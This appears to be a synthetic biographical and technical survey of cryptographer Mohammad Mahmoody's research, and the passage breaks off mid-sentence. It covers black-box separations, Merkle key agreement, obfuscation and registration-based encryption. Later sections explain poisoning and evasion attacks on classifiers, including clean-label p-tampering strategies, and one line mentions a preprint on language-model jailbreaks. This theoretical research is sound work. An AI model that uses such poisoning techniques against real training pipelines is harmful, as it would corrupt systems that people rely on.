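# Mohammad Mahmoody: his career and research in cryptography and adversarial machine learning

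## Career, grants and the background to his research

Mohammad Mahmoody is a theoretical computer scientist who works on cryptography and the security of machine learning. Most of his results are negative, proving that one cryptographic tool cannot be built from another or that a learning algorithm cannot withstand an attacker with certain powers. On his University of Virginia homepage, he describes himself as "mostly interested in understanding the inherent barriers" in the areas he studies. Designers can learn from such results which constructions to stop looking for, and often which assumption they would have to change to succeed.

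Mahmoody received his doctorate from Princeton in 2010 and joined the University of Virginia in 2013. Until 2017 he published almost entirely on cryptography and on computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Since then he has worked on both cryptography and machine learning, and he wrote most of his early machine learning papers with Saeed Mahloujifar, then his doctoral student.

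### Terms from cryptography

A *primitive* is a basic cryptographic tool, such as encryption or a digital signature, used to build larger systems. For example, a messaging app may use encryption to hide the text of a message and signatures to let the recipient check who wrote it.

The most basic primitive in common use is the *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. For example, a computer can multiply two thousand-digit primes in well under a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time. Almost every other primitive requires one-way functions, in the sense that it could be used to build one. Cryptographers assume without proof that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

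When theorists call a problem "hard", they usually mean hard for a *polynomial-time adversary*, an attacker whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Such an attacker can carry out an attack that takes n³ steps on an n-bit key, but can't search through all 2ⁿ keys. For a 128-bit key, n³ is about two million, while 2ⁿ has 39 digits.

A *random oracle* is an idealised hash function. An ordinary hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. A random oracle is a public random function that every party can use only by querying it. If Alice and Bob both query "apple", they receive the same random string, and neither learns anything about the value at "apples". Engineers replace the oracle with a concrete hash function, so a security proof in this model is good evidence that a real system is secure, but not a guarantee.

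A *black-box separation* is a proof that one cryptographic primitive cannot be built from another using only the other's inputs and outputs. In the classic example, from 1989, Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that one-way functions, used in this way, do not yield key agreement, a protocol that lets two strangers agree on a secret over a public channel.

Such proofs often use a random oracle, which is one-way because inverting it takes an enormous number of queries. Suppose that an attacker making only a modest number of queries can break every key-agreement protocol whose parties have only the oracle to work with. The attacker is allowed unlimited computing time, since the oracle's hardness depends only on the number of queries. Then no black-box construction of key agreement from one-way functions can be secure, because it would have to work with the oracle as its one-way function,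 and the attacker would break the resulting protocol. The argument does not cover constructions that use the primitive's program code, so a separation rules out the usual way of building one primitive from another but leaves some less common ways open.

### Terms from machine learning

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new inputs into categories. Its *risk* is the probability that it errs on a fresh example. If D is the distribution from which examples come, c(x) the correct label of an example x and h(x) the classifier's label, then

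Risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

A spam filter that misfiles three out of every hundred new messages has a risk of 0.03.

In a *poisoning attack*, the adversary changes some of the training data so that the trained model does worse. For instance, a spammer could open a few hundred mail accounts and mark his own advertisements as legitimate until the filter learns to let them through. In an *evasion attack*, the adversary instead changes an input slightly at test time so that the model makes an error. Researchers call the changed input an *adversarial example*. A spammer could create one by respelling "free" as "fr3e" to get an advertisement past the filter.

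The attacker's computing power also matters. If a harmful change to an input or data set exists but takes too long to find, the model is safe against polynomial-time adversaries, though not against those with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers have relied on this kind of gap for decades, and Mahmoody and Mahloujifar later asked whether learning systems could do the same.

### Education and posts

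Mahmoody won a gold medal in Iran's National Olympiad in Informatics in 1999, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023). He studied computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran from 2000 to 2004 and came first in the national graduate entrance examination in computer science in his final year. His earliest journal papers, from 2006 and 2007, are on combinatorics. Omid Etesami, a co-author on both, worked with him again more than a decade later on the mathematics behind attacks on learning.

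From 2005 to 2010 Mahmoody was a doctoral student at Princeton under Boaz Barak, with whom he wrote his first two cryptography papers, on the limits of signatures and of key agreement. Princeton gave him its Gordon Wu Prize for Excellence in 2009. He then spent three years at Cornell as a postdoctoral researcher under Rafael Pass. The University of Virginia appointed him assistant professor of computer science in August 2013 and promoted him to associate professor with tenure in August 2019. He spent most of the period from July 2019 to August 2020 as a visiting research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley.

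Mahmoody's teaching changed less than his research. The fourteen courses he lists at Virginia between spring 2014 and spring 2023 are all in cryptography, algorithms, discrete mathematics or the theory of computation.

### Grants and the turn to machine learning

Most of Mahmoody's outside funding came from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), beginning in 2014 with a CAREER award, the foundation's grant for promising early-career faculty. Virginia's engineering school also gave him three internal Research Innovation Awards, but he doesn't list their amounts.

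| Period | Title | Source | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014–May 2019 | Separations in Cryptography (CAREER award) | NSF | $423,000 |
| 2017–2018 | Machine Learning in Adversarial Contexts | Virginia | not given |
| August 2017–July 2018 | Supplement to a grant of Sanjam Garg | Subcontract from Berkeley | $190,000, of which $110,000 to Virginia |
| 2018–2019 | Revisiting Algorithmic Fairness and its Robustness in Adversarial Settings | Virginia | not given |
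| 2019–2020 | Privacy-preserving machine learning via robust learning and noisy computation | Virginia | not given |
| October 2019–September 2022 | Barriers in Adversarially Robust Learning | NSF | $400,000 |
| December 2019–November 2023 | New Directions in Public-Key and Identity-Based Encryption | NSF | $1,097,000, of which $497,224 to Virginia |

The titles show fairly closely when Mahmoody changed fields. Machine learning first appears in the internal award for 2017–2018, for a project led by his Virginia colleague David Evans. In November 2017 Mahmoody lectured at Berkeley on his first paper with Mahloujifar, which covers attacks on both cryptographic primitives and learning algorithms. A year later he led an internal project on algorithmic fairness himself. By October 2019, four months after his CAREER grant ended, the NSF was funding him to study learning in its own right. His vocabulary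 changed little, as "separations" in 2014 and "barriers" in 2019 both refer to proofs that something cannot work.

Mahmoody also continued to work in cryptography. The largest grant on the list, for encryption research, started two months after the one on robust learning. He shared it with Sanjam Garg, a cryptographer at Berkeley and a frequent co-author. Its topics include identity-based encryption, in which a sender needs only the recipient's name or e-mail address instead of a long public key. In its notice of the award, UVA Engineering described the aim as better protocols for keeping information secure on insecure networks.

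His publications show the same pattern. His CV lists 49 conference papers up to early 2023. The first 22 are all on cryptography or complexity. The later 27 begin with the 2017 paper with Mahloujifar. Judging by their titles, 15 of these are on learning systems, ten are on cryptography, and two are on coin tossing and concentration, mathematical topics used in both fields.

### Students and postdocs

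| Name | At Virginia | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ameer Mohammed | PhD, 2013–2018 | Assistant professor, Kuwait University |
| Saeed Mahloujifar | PhD, 2015–2020 | Postdoc, Princeton |
| Ji Gao | PhD, 2019–2022 | Meta |
| Soheil Nematihaji | Master's, 2014–2016 | InMoment |
| Saba Eskandarian | Master's, 2015–2016 | PhD student, Stanford |
| Ahmadreza Rahimi | Master's, 2017–2020 | PhD student, Max Planck Institute |
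| Caleb Smith | Master's, 2017–2020 | DZYNE Technologies |
| Wei Qi | Master's, 2022 | Doctoral study, in progress in March 2023 |
| Abtin Afshar | Master's | PhD student, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Elahe Sadeghi | Visiting student, 2021–2022 | PhD student, University of Texas at Austin |
| Mohammad Hajiabadi | Postdoc, 2018 | Assistant professor, Pennsylvania State University, then Waterloo |
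| Dimitrios Diochnos | Postdoc, 2018–2019 | Assistant professor, University of Oklahoma |

The group's work divided along the same lines as the grants. Mohammed and Nematihaji wrote with Mahmoody on program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but reveals as little as possible about how it works. Mahloujifar and Diochnos worked with him on attacks against learning, and Gao on poisoning and the deletion of personal data from trained models. Hajiabadi, a cryptographer, was a postdoc with both Garg and Mahmoody and spent the first half of 2018 in Virginia, according to his page, *Mohammad Hajiabadi*. Mahmoody's CV of March 2023 still lists Afshar as a doctoral student at Virginia, but Afshar later described his time there as a master's degree on his page, *Ph.D. Student*. He moved to Wisconsin to work under Rishab Goyal.

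### Service to the two fields

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and a programme committee of researchers decides which papers each conference accepts. Between 2011 and 2023 Mahmoody sat on eight committees for the Theory of Cryptography Conference (TCC), which specialises in his original subject, and on three for CRYPTO and two for EUROCRYPT, which are larger conferences. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs all three, lists him on the committees for CRYPTO 2022 and TCC 2022.

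Mahmoody later joined committees in machine learning, starting with NeurIPS in 2020, three years after his first paper on learning algorithms. By 2023 he had served on eight committees for the field's three main conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. ICLR gave him an outstanding reviewer award in 2021.

He also helped organise crypto days in the Washington, DC, area from 2014 to 2021. In July 2019 he, Iftach Haitner, Yuval Ishai and Pooya Farshim ran a workshop on lower bounds in cryptography in Bertinoro, Italy. He and Elette Boyle edited *Theory of Cryptography* (2024), the four-volume proceedings of the TCC meeting in Milan in December 2024. The proceedings contain 68 of the 172 papers submitted.

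### Public talks

In February 2015 Mahmoody gave a TEDx talk at the University of Virginia, "Assumptions in Cryptography: How Do Cryptographers Sleep Well?" Nearly all his other talks were for specialists, and recordings of several are available through his homepage. Those from 2016 and 2017 are about the limits of obfuscation. At the Bertinoro workshop in 2019 he connected the limits of robust learning with attacks on coin-tossing protocols, in which parties who distrust each other try to agree on a random bit. He returned to that connection at a workshop of the CRYPTO conference in August 2020. His Google seminar in June 2022 was about machine unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a model after training, and its effect on privacy. None of the talks he lists for 2010 to 2022 is about AI policy or large-scale risks from AI.

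### Present position

An undated entry in UVA Engineering's *Faculty* directory lists him as an associate professor of computer science. He uses the same title on his Virginia homepage, where the newest entries date from 2023. On a newer personal page, *Homepage of Mohammad Mahmoody*, he describes his career in the past tense, up to his 2019 promotion, and names no current employer.

Whether Mahmoody still holds the Virginia post is uncertain. In Beigi, Etesami and colleagues' 2025 conference paper, *New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces*, his three co-authors give institutions, but he gives only "Charlottesville, VA, USA", the university's home city. The *Mohammad Mahmoody* entry on the bibliography site csauthors still lists him at Virginia, but an automatic listing is weak evidence of his current job.

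He has continued to publish. His csauthors entry lists at least 80 items from 2006 to 2025, but it counts some results more than once because it includes preprints as well as conference and journal versions. The items later than his CV include a 2024 paper on watermarks for text from language models and an April 2025 preprint on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training.

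## Doctoral and later work on what cryptography cannot do

Mahmoody wrote his doctoral thesis, *Studies in the Efficiency and (versus) Security of Cryptographic Tasks* (2010), under the name Mohammad Mahmoody-Ghidary. It is about how efficient a scheme can be at a given level of security and which unproven assumptions cryptography needs.

The question about efficiency matters in practice because the public-key systems in common use depend on problems such as factoring, which have a lot of mathematical structure that attackers can exploit. Known factoring algorithms are much faster than trying every possible factor, and a large quantum computer could factor efficiently. Hash functions and ciphers such as AES behave more like random functions, so they have less structure to exploit. Mahmoody therefore studied how well key agreement and digital signatures can work when built only from these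 tools.

### Merkle's key agreement and the attack on it

In 1974, Ralph Merkle proposed the first key-agreement protocol in the open literature, for a course project at Berkeley that his instructor rejected. In *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, Barak and Mahmoody (2008) describe a version that uses a random oracle whose inputs are the numbers from 1 to n². Alice picks 10n of these numbers at random, queries the oracle on each and sends Bob the answers. Bob does the same with 10n numbers of his own. They then look for an answer that appears on both lists and use the number that produced it as their key.

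Suppose n is one million. Alice and Bob each query ten million numbers chosen at random from a trillion. On average they have 100 numbers in common, and the chance that they have none is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An eavesdropper, Eve, can see which answer appears on both lists but not which number produced it. She has to try numbers until one fits, which takes half a trillion queries on average, or 50,000 times as many as Alice makes. Ignoring constant factors, Alice and Bob each make n queries and Eve makes n². The gap widens as computers get faster, because Alice and Bob can then use a larger n.

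The protocol is still not very practical. According to *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021), a quadratic gap could be good enough on modern hardware, but the parties have to send each other a huge amount of data. In the example above, ten million answers of 16 bytes each come to 160 megabytes in each direction.

In their 1989 paper, Impagliazzo and Rudich showed that an eavesdropper can break any protocol of this kind, however clever, with about n⁶ log n queries. They started with protocols in which each party makes one query before each message. After every message, their eavesdropper invents about 1000·n·log n complete histories for the sender that fit everything she has seen, and makes every query that occurs in any of them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about n³ queries over the whole protocol. Converting an arbitrary protocol into this form squares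 that number.

For n = one million, Merkle's protocol takes 10¹² queries to break, while the 1989 attack uses about 10³⁶, which left a wide gap. Barak and Mahmoody note that a protocol taking 10⁹ operations to run and 10⁵⁴ to break would be secure enough for many purposes, and the 1989 attack did not rule out such a protocol.

They closed the gap in a paper for the CRYPTO conference in 2009, under the title "Merkle Puzzles are Optimal". Suppose that Alice and Bob make at most n queries each and end up with the same key with probability ρ. Then for any δ between 0 and ρ, Eve can find Bob's key with probability at least ρ − δ by making

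O(n²/δ²) queries,

which means at most a constant times n²/δ². No protocol that uses only a random oracle can therefore beat Merkle's by more than a constant factor, however many messages the parties exchange.

The attack works because Alice and Bob can keep a secret from Eve only through queries that both of them have made. Eve can't see which queries those are, so she makes every query that one of the parties had a reasonable chance of making. Austrin, Chung and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Key Agreements from Quantum Random Oracles* (2022), give a simple version for protocols in which the parties always agree:

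1. Eve reads the whole conversation. For each possible query, she works out the probability that Alice made it, given the conversation and the oracle answers that Eve already has.
2. If some query has a probability of at least ε, Eve makes it, updates her probabilities and looks again.
3. When no such query is left, she invents a complete history for Alice that fits everything she knows, and outputs the key that this imaginary Alice would have.

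Eve makes at most n/ε queries on average, because each one has at least an ε chance of being one of Alice's, and Alice made at most n.

Eve finds the key because the imaginary Alice usually has the same key as the real Bob. Any query of Bob's that Eve has not made has a chance below ε of appearing in the imaginary history. Bob made at most n queries, so with probability at least 1 − nε, the imaginary history and Bob's share no query that Eve has missed. In that case, some oracle fits both histories. The protocol always produces agreement, so with that oracle the imaginary Alice and the real Bob must have the same key. With ε = 1/(10n), Eve makes at most 10n² queries on average and succeeds at least 90% of the time.

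The last step fails for protocols that occasionally end in disagreement, including Merkle's. Barak and Mahmoody needed a much longer proof to cover these protocols. They showed that once Eve has asked enough of the likely queries, Alice's and Bob's histories are almost independent from her point of view. Other cryptographers have used this result to find the limits of random oracles in coin tossing and secure computation.

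The theorem applies to every black-box construction of key agreement from a one-way function, a collision-resistant hash function or anything else that a random oracle can supply. It does not apply to Diffie–Hellman or RSA, whose security comes from algebra. The n² bound counts only Eve's queries, so her attack could in practice take far more than n² steps.

### Signatures from hash functions

Barak and Mahmoody had already studied digital signatures in a 2007 paper, which became another chapter of the thesis. Leslie Lamport had shown in 1979 how to sign a single message with a hash function. For each bit of the message, the signer prepares two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of both. To sign, she reveals the secret that matches each bit. Anyone can then hash the revealed secrets and check the results against the published hashes. To change a bit, a forger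 has to invert the hash.

This needs a number of hash evaluations proportional to the length of the message, and Barak and Mahmoody proved that no black-box scheme can do much better. If the parties make at most q queries to a random oracle, an attacker can forge a signature with at most

2^O(q) queries.

A scheme must therefore make on the order of 128 queries to force an attacker to make 2¹²⁸ queries, if the messages are long enough. Message authentication codes, in which the sender and recipient share a secret key, reach the same level of security with a single query.

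The bound restricts designers much less than the one for key agreement. Each extra query can multiply a forger's work by a constant, so hash-based signatures can be extremely secure with a moderate number of queries. In key agreement, doubling the honest parties' work only quadruples the eavesdropper's.

### Can cryptography rest on P ≠ NP?

Almost all cryptography requires P to differ from NP, so theorists would like to show that this is also enough. But P ≠ NP concerns the worst case. It means that no fast algorithm solves every instance of a problem such as SAT, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A problem can have some very hard instances even if most are easy, but a cipher must be hard to break when its key is picked at random.

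The usual way to show that breaking the cipher is at least as hard as solving SAT would be a black-box reduction, a fast randomised algorithm that could solve SAT given any device that breaks the cipher. In two papers from 2010, Mahmoody and his co-authors gave evidence that such reductions are unlikely to exist.

He and David Xiao proved that a reduction of this kind for one-way functions would give SAT a program checker, a fast procedure that tests a program's answer to a particular SAT question by running the program on further questions. A "yes" is easy to check because the checker can use the program to find a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. Whether a "no" could also be checked had been an open problem for more than two decades.

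Mahmoody, Iftach Haitner and Xiao studied collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output. A reduction here would give a prover a new way to convince a sceptical verifier that a formula has no satisfying assignment, using little more than the ability to solve SAT. Provers in the known protocols had to count satisfying assignments, which theorists believe is much harder.

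Finding one of the reductions would also solve a problem that complexity theorists had failed to solve for years. That is a good reason to try other approaches, but neither paper shows that the reductions are impossible.

In the last part of the thesis, Mahmoody studied whether physical devices could replace unproven assumptions. He assumed that parties can exchange hardware tokens that compute a function, have no memory and can't be opened. With such tokens, a party can commit to a value without revealing it, and can prove a statement without revealing anything else, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. General two-party computation is impossible in this model unless the parties can build new tokens around the ones they receive.

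### Time-lock puzzles and obfuscation

After moving to Cornell, Mahmoody applied the same kind of analysis to time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle seals a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a certain time, however many computers they use. An obvious design is to hash a value, hash the result, and continue for a billion steps, using the final value as the key. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the previous one. But the person who makes the puzzle also has to compute all billion steps.

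In 2011 Mahmoody, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan proved that every puzzle built only from a random oracle has this defect. If the maker makes n queries to create the puzzle, a solver with enough computers can solve it in n rounds, making many queries at once in each round but only a polynomial number overall. A useful puzzle needs structure that gives its maker a shortcut. In the best-known design, by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner, the solver repeatedly squares a number modulo a large product of two primes, and the maker can skip most of the work because she knows the primes.

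The result also gave an attack on key agreement that takes fewer rounds. According to Barak and Mahmoody, the original attack can take around n² rounds, making one query after another. The new one takes n rounds but needs about n³ queries. They left open whether an attack could achieve both n² queries and about n rounds.

At Virginia, Mahmoody turned to program obfuscation. Most research in this area is about *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers have used this modest-sounding guarantee to build almost every other primitive. The first candidate, from 2013, relied on new and little-tested algebraic tools, so researchers wanted to know whether they could build it from older assumptions instead.

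In "Lower Bounds on Assumptions behind Indistinguishability Obfuscation" (2016), Mahmoody, Ameer Mohammed, Soheil Nematihaji, Rafael Pass and abhi shelat proved that no black-box construction of indistinguishability obfuscation can start from collision-resistant hash functions, or from anything else that a random oracle supplies, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems built on top of NP, and most theorists believe that it has infinitely many distinct levels. The result needs some condition of this kind, because if P equalled NP, obfuscation would be possible without any assumption.

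They also considered stronger starting points, including trapdoor permutations, which are easy to invert only for someone who holds a secret. A black-box construction of an obfuscator from one of these would yield a way to build public-key encryption from any one-way function, which cryptographers have failed to do for decades. The argument again uses likely queries. Someone who obfuscates a program can run the result on many random inputs, note which oracle queries come up often and attach the answers to the program. The program then works on most inputs without an oracle, and even this imperfect obfuscator, combined with a one-way function, is enough to build public-key encryption.

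In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions. Their construction uses the code of its components, so it does not contradict the 2016 result.

### Registration-based encryption

Mahmoody's best-known construction addresses a weakness of identity-based encryption, which needs a central authority to issue everyone's secret keys. That authority, and anyone who breaks into it, can read every message.

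In 2018 Sanjam Garg, Mohammad Hajiabadi, Mahmoody and Ahmadreza Rahimi proposed *registration-based encryption*, which replaces this authority with a "key curator" that holds no secrets. Users create their own secret and public keys and send the curator only the public ones. The curator condenses all the registered keys into one short public value. To encrypt a message, a sender needs this value and the recipient's name, as in identity-based encryption.

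The curator does this with a hash tree. Each leaf holds a user's name and public key, each node above holds a hash of the two nodes below it, and the public value comes from the root. The ciphertext contains an obfuscated program with the message inside. If a user supplies a valid path from the root to the leaf that holds the recipient's name, the program encrypts the message under the public key in that leaf. Only the recipient has the secret key needed to decrypt the result.

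The main drawback is that users occasionally have to ask the curator for an update, because paths change as new people register. To limit these updates, the curator keeps several trees and merges two whenever they are the same size. A user's tree at least doubles in size each time it is merged, so among a million users nobody needs more than about 20 updates.

Obfuscation made the original scheme far too slow for real use. The same paper contains a version based on standard assumptions, in which registering a user takes much longer, and a 2019 follow-up removed that drawback. In 2022 Mahmoody, Wei Qi and Rahimi proved that the number of updates can't fall much below log n if the public value stays short and the timing of updates depends only on when users registered. The known schemes all have this kind of timing, so their number of updates was already close to the minimum.

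### Key agreement with quantum computers

In 2022 Mahmoody also returned to the subject of his thesis. The attack on Merkle-style protocols assumes that Alice and Bob query the oracle on one input at a time, but a quantum computer can query it on a superposition of many inputs. In 2018 Akinori Hosoyamada and Takashi Yamakawa asked whether two people with quantum computers, communicating over an ordinary network, could use such queries to agree on a key that Eve cannot find with polynomially many queries.

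Austrin and colleagues, including Mahmoody, made the first progress towards an answer. They proved that if only one of Alice and Bob has a quantum computer and they always agree on the key, Eve can find it with O(d²) ordinary queries, where d is the total number of queries Alice and Bob make. Merkle's quadratic gap is therefore still the limit in this case.

If both parties have quantum computers, the original attack fails, because each query may include every possible input with a small weight. Austrin and colleagues redefined a likely query as one whose answer has probably left a trace in the joint state of the parties and the oracle. Eve makes all the likely queries and then picks the more likely key. Their proof that she succeeds relies on the unproven Polynomial Compatibility Conjecture.

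The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables stand for the oracle's answers. The *influence* of a variable measures how much the polynomial's value typically changes when that variable changes. Roughly, the conjecture is that for any two low-degree polynomials in which no variable has much influence, there is a point where both are nonzero.

Suppose that Eve has made all the likely queries and the key could still be either 0 or 1. One polynomial describes the oracles that fit a key of 0, and another describes those that fit a key of 1. The conjecture implies that some oracle fits both. With that oracle, Alice could end up with 0 while Bob ends up with 1, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree.

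If the conjecture is true, Eve needs only a polynomial number of queries. Without it, Austrin and colleagues could prove only that about 2^(dm)·d² queries are enough, where m is the length of each oracle answer in bits.

The conjecture is no longer needed here. *Impossibility of Perfectly Complete Many-Round Key Agreement in the QROM* (Li, Li and colleagues, August 2026) proves that O(d⁵) ordinary queries always suffice for Eve to find the key if Alice and Bob always agree and each oracle answer is a single bit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in a single conversation. For any conversation between Alice and Bob, at most 2^(2d) keys are possible. Eve repeatedly halves the set of candidates, using O(d⁴) queries each time to find which half contains the key.

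Austrin and colleagues found a reason why protocols that occasionally fail are harder to attack. A general attack using only ordinary queries would prove the Simulation Conjecture. According to this conjecture, an ordinary algorithm can estimate how likely a quantum algorithm is to answer "yes", for most random oracles, without making many more queries. If the conjecture were false, some quantum algorithm would answer "yes" with a probability that ordinary algorithms can't estimate. Alice and Bob could each run that quantum algorithm, get nearly the same number without communicating, and turn it into a key that no eavesdropper without a quantum computer could find.

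Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had shown in 2009 that the Simulation Conjecture follows from a conjecture about polynomials, now called the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It concerns polynomials that stay between 0 and 1 when every variable is 0 or 1. If such a polynomial has degree d and variance ε, the conjecture is that some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of ε/d. An ordinary algorithm could then query the most influential variable, substitute the answer and repeat until little uncertainty remained about the polynomial's value.

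Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved this in November 2026 with an influence of at least (ε/d)⁷. An unreleased Anthropic model found the proof, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. The Simulation Conjecture follows from this result. An ordinary algorithm can estimate the result of a T-query quantum algorithm to within ε, for all but a fraction δ of oracles, using at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ queries. This bound is polynomial, but for ten quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1 it is about 10³⁵.

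This means that the 2022 paper's secure protocol, described above, cannot exist in that form, because it needed the Simulation Conjecture to be false. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that most researchers had not expected quantum speedups of this type anyway. The more useful consequence is that a known obstacle to a general attack with ordinary queries is gone.

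The proof does not provide that attack. Austrin and colleagues saw how to use the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture only when Alice and Bob exchange no messages, and they knew of no way to derive either that conjecture or their own from the other. Their results on protocols that always agree did not depend on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and are unchanged. The simulation also covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that for some search problems, a quantum computer with a random oracle needs exponentially fewer queries than an ordinary one.

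In *Towards the Impossibility of Imperfectly Complete Key Agreement in the QROM*, Kitagawa, Nishimaki and colleagues (2026) broke some protocols in which the two parties occasionally fail to agree on a key. One of their attacks works when one party makes only ordinary, non-quantum queries and the number of messages is fixed. Another allows any number of messages but requires both parties to make only ordinary queries until the final round, and it uses Barak and Mahmoody's attack as a step. As of August 2026, the case in which both parties may make quantum queries throughout and sometimes disagree was still open.

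## From tampered randomness to the limits of robust learning

Mahmoody's work on machine learning grew out of a question about tampering with random numbers. Encryption needs random bits, and a virus on the sender's computer might be able to influence some of them. In *On the Impossibility of Cryptography with Tamperable Randomness* (Austrin, Chung and colleagues, 2014), Mahmoody and four coauthors studied how much harm such a virus could do if it controlled only a small share of the bits.

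They called the attack *p-tampering*. The computer generates its random bits one at a time, and each bit independently falls under the virus's control with probability p. The virus can set each bit it controls to either value, based on the earlier bits but not the later ones.

Suppose the attacker wants some function of all the bits to equal 1. If the function simply returns the first bit, its mean is normally 0.5. With p = 0.1, the virus sets that bit to 1 a tenth of the time and leaves it random otherwise, so the mean rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Some functions are much easier to influence. If the function is the majority vote of 1,001 bits, a virus that sets every bit it controls to 1 makes the result 1 more than 99.9% of the time.

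Austrin and colleagues proved that no balanced yes-or-no function is much harder to influence than the first bit. If the function takes the values −1 and 1 and has mean μ, the virus can raise the mean to at least

μ + p(1 − |μ| − ε),

where ε is an estimation error that shrinks as the virus does more work. On this scale the first bit goes from a mean of 0 to 0.1, which is the same shift as from 0.5 to 0.55. The virus uses a greedy strategy. Whenever it controls a bit, it tries both values, fills in the remaining bits at random many times, and keeps the value with the higher average.

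The greedy strategy can fail if the function also takes values between −1 and 1. Suppose the function is always 0.01 when the first bit is 0, and either −1 or 1, with an average of −0.01, when the first bit is 1. A greedy virus picks 0 and gets 0.01, although it could have achieved more by picking 1 and tampering with later bits. Austrin and colleagues therefore used a "mildly greedy" strategy. The virus picks a random value for the bit, completes the sequence at random once, and computes the function. The higher the result, the more likely it is to keep the bit instead of flipping it. This raises the mean by at least p/5 times the function's variance. The bound has to depend on the variance because tampering cannot change the mean of a constant function.

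This is enough to break encryption. The virus chooses a yes-or-no test on ciphertexts and tampers with the random bits so that encryptions of one message pass the test more often than encryptions of another. An outsider who knows the test can then guess the message with an advantage proportional to p. The virus needs no contact with the outsider and no information about which message the sender is encrypting. Signatures can remain secure under weak tampering, where p shrinks as the keys get longer, because the tampering multiplies a forger's negligible chance of success by too little to make it significant.

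### From random bits to training examples

In 2017 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extended the attack from single bits to blocks, which can be drawn from any distribution. Mahloujifar was Mahmoody's doctoral student and kept working with him on these questions until leaving for Princeton in 2020.

The mildly greedy strategy doesn't work for blocks, because a block has no opposite to flip to. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker instead draws a candidate block, completes the sequence at random and computes the function. If the result is high, the attacker is likely to keep the candidate. Otherwise, the attacker is likely to replace it with a fresh draw. The gain is still proportional to p times the variance.

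A block can also be a labelled training example, which makes the whole sequence a training set. If the function is 1 when a model trained on that set misclassifies a particular e-mail and 0 otherwise, an attacker who raises the function's mean makes that error more likely. The attack on random bits then becomes a poisoning attack that works against any deterministic learning algorithm.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, improved the bound. Let μ be the average error on the target without an attack, and let ν be the variance of that error over random training sets. A polynomial-time attacker can increase the average error by at least

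pν / (1 − p + pμ),

minus an error term that can be as small as the attacker wants. For a deterministic classifier, ν is μ(1 − μ), and the error after the attack simplifies to μ / (1 − p + pμ). If the model would normally get the target wrong for 10% of training sets, an attacker with p = 0.1 can raise this to about 11%, and one with p = 0.5 to about 18%. These are guarantees against every learner, and many learners would do worse.

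The attack works even though every example the attacker inserts has a correct label, because the attacker can still choose which true examples the learner sees. For example, a classifier might give each e-mail the label of the most similar one in its training set. To get an advertisement through, the attacker can supply real, correctly labelled business mail that resembles it. Someone checking the training set would find no mistakes, and every inserted example could have turned up by chance.

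The attacker needs a particular target, however. Mahloujifar and colleagues also studied attackers who want to raise the model's risk on random examples, for tasks where some available rule classifies everything correctly. If every rule that fits enough training data is accurate, p-tampering can't prevent learning. About a fraction 1 − p of the examples are still random and untouched, and all the labels are correct, so a learner whose rule fits the whole set does about as well as if it had trained only on the untouched examples.

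This protection disappears if the attacker can look at each example before deciding whether to replace it. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of input and the attacker may replace 10% of the training set. Each kind makes up about 5% of the data, so the attacker can remove every example of one kind. The learner then has to guess the label for that kind, however much data it collects.

### Concentration of measure

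The attacks above change a fixed fraction of the data and often gain little. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody found much stronger attacks using *concentration of measure*, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies near any set that is not very small.

A classifier's *error region* is the set of inputs it gets wrong, and its risk is the probability of that set. An evasion attack succeeds if a small enough change moves an input into the error region. If the space is concentrated, almost every input is close to the error region, no matter how the classifier was built.

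To state the theorem, let α(b) be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of it. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. Then:

- If the risk is greater than α(b₁), changes of size b₁ can make the classifier err on more than half of all inputs.
- If also α(b₂) ≤ γ, changes of size b₁ + b₂ can make it err on at least a fraction 1 − γ.

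To prove the first part, suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther than b₁ from the error region. By concentration, all but a fraction α(b₁) of the space would be within b₁ of those inputs. The error region is larger than α(b₁), so part of it would also be within b₁ of them, which is a contradiction. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b₁ of the error region, and applying concentration again to this set gives the second part.

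For inputs with n independent coordinates, the size of a change is the number of coordinates changed. Let d(x) be the number needed to move an input x into the error region. Changing one coordinate of x changes d(x) by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far d(x) can stray from its mean a:

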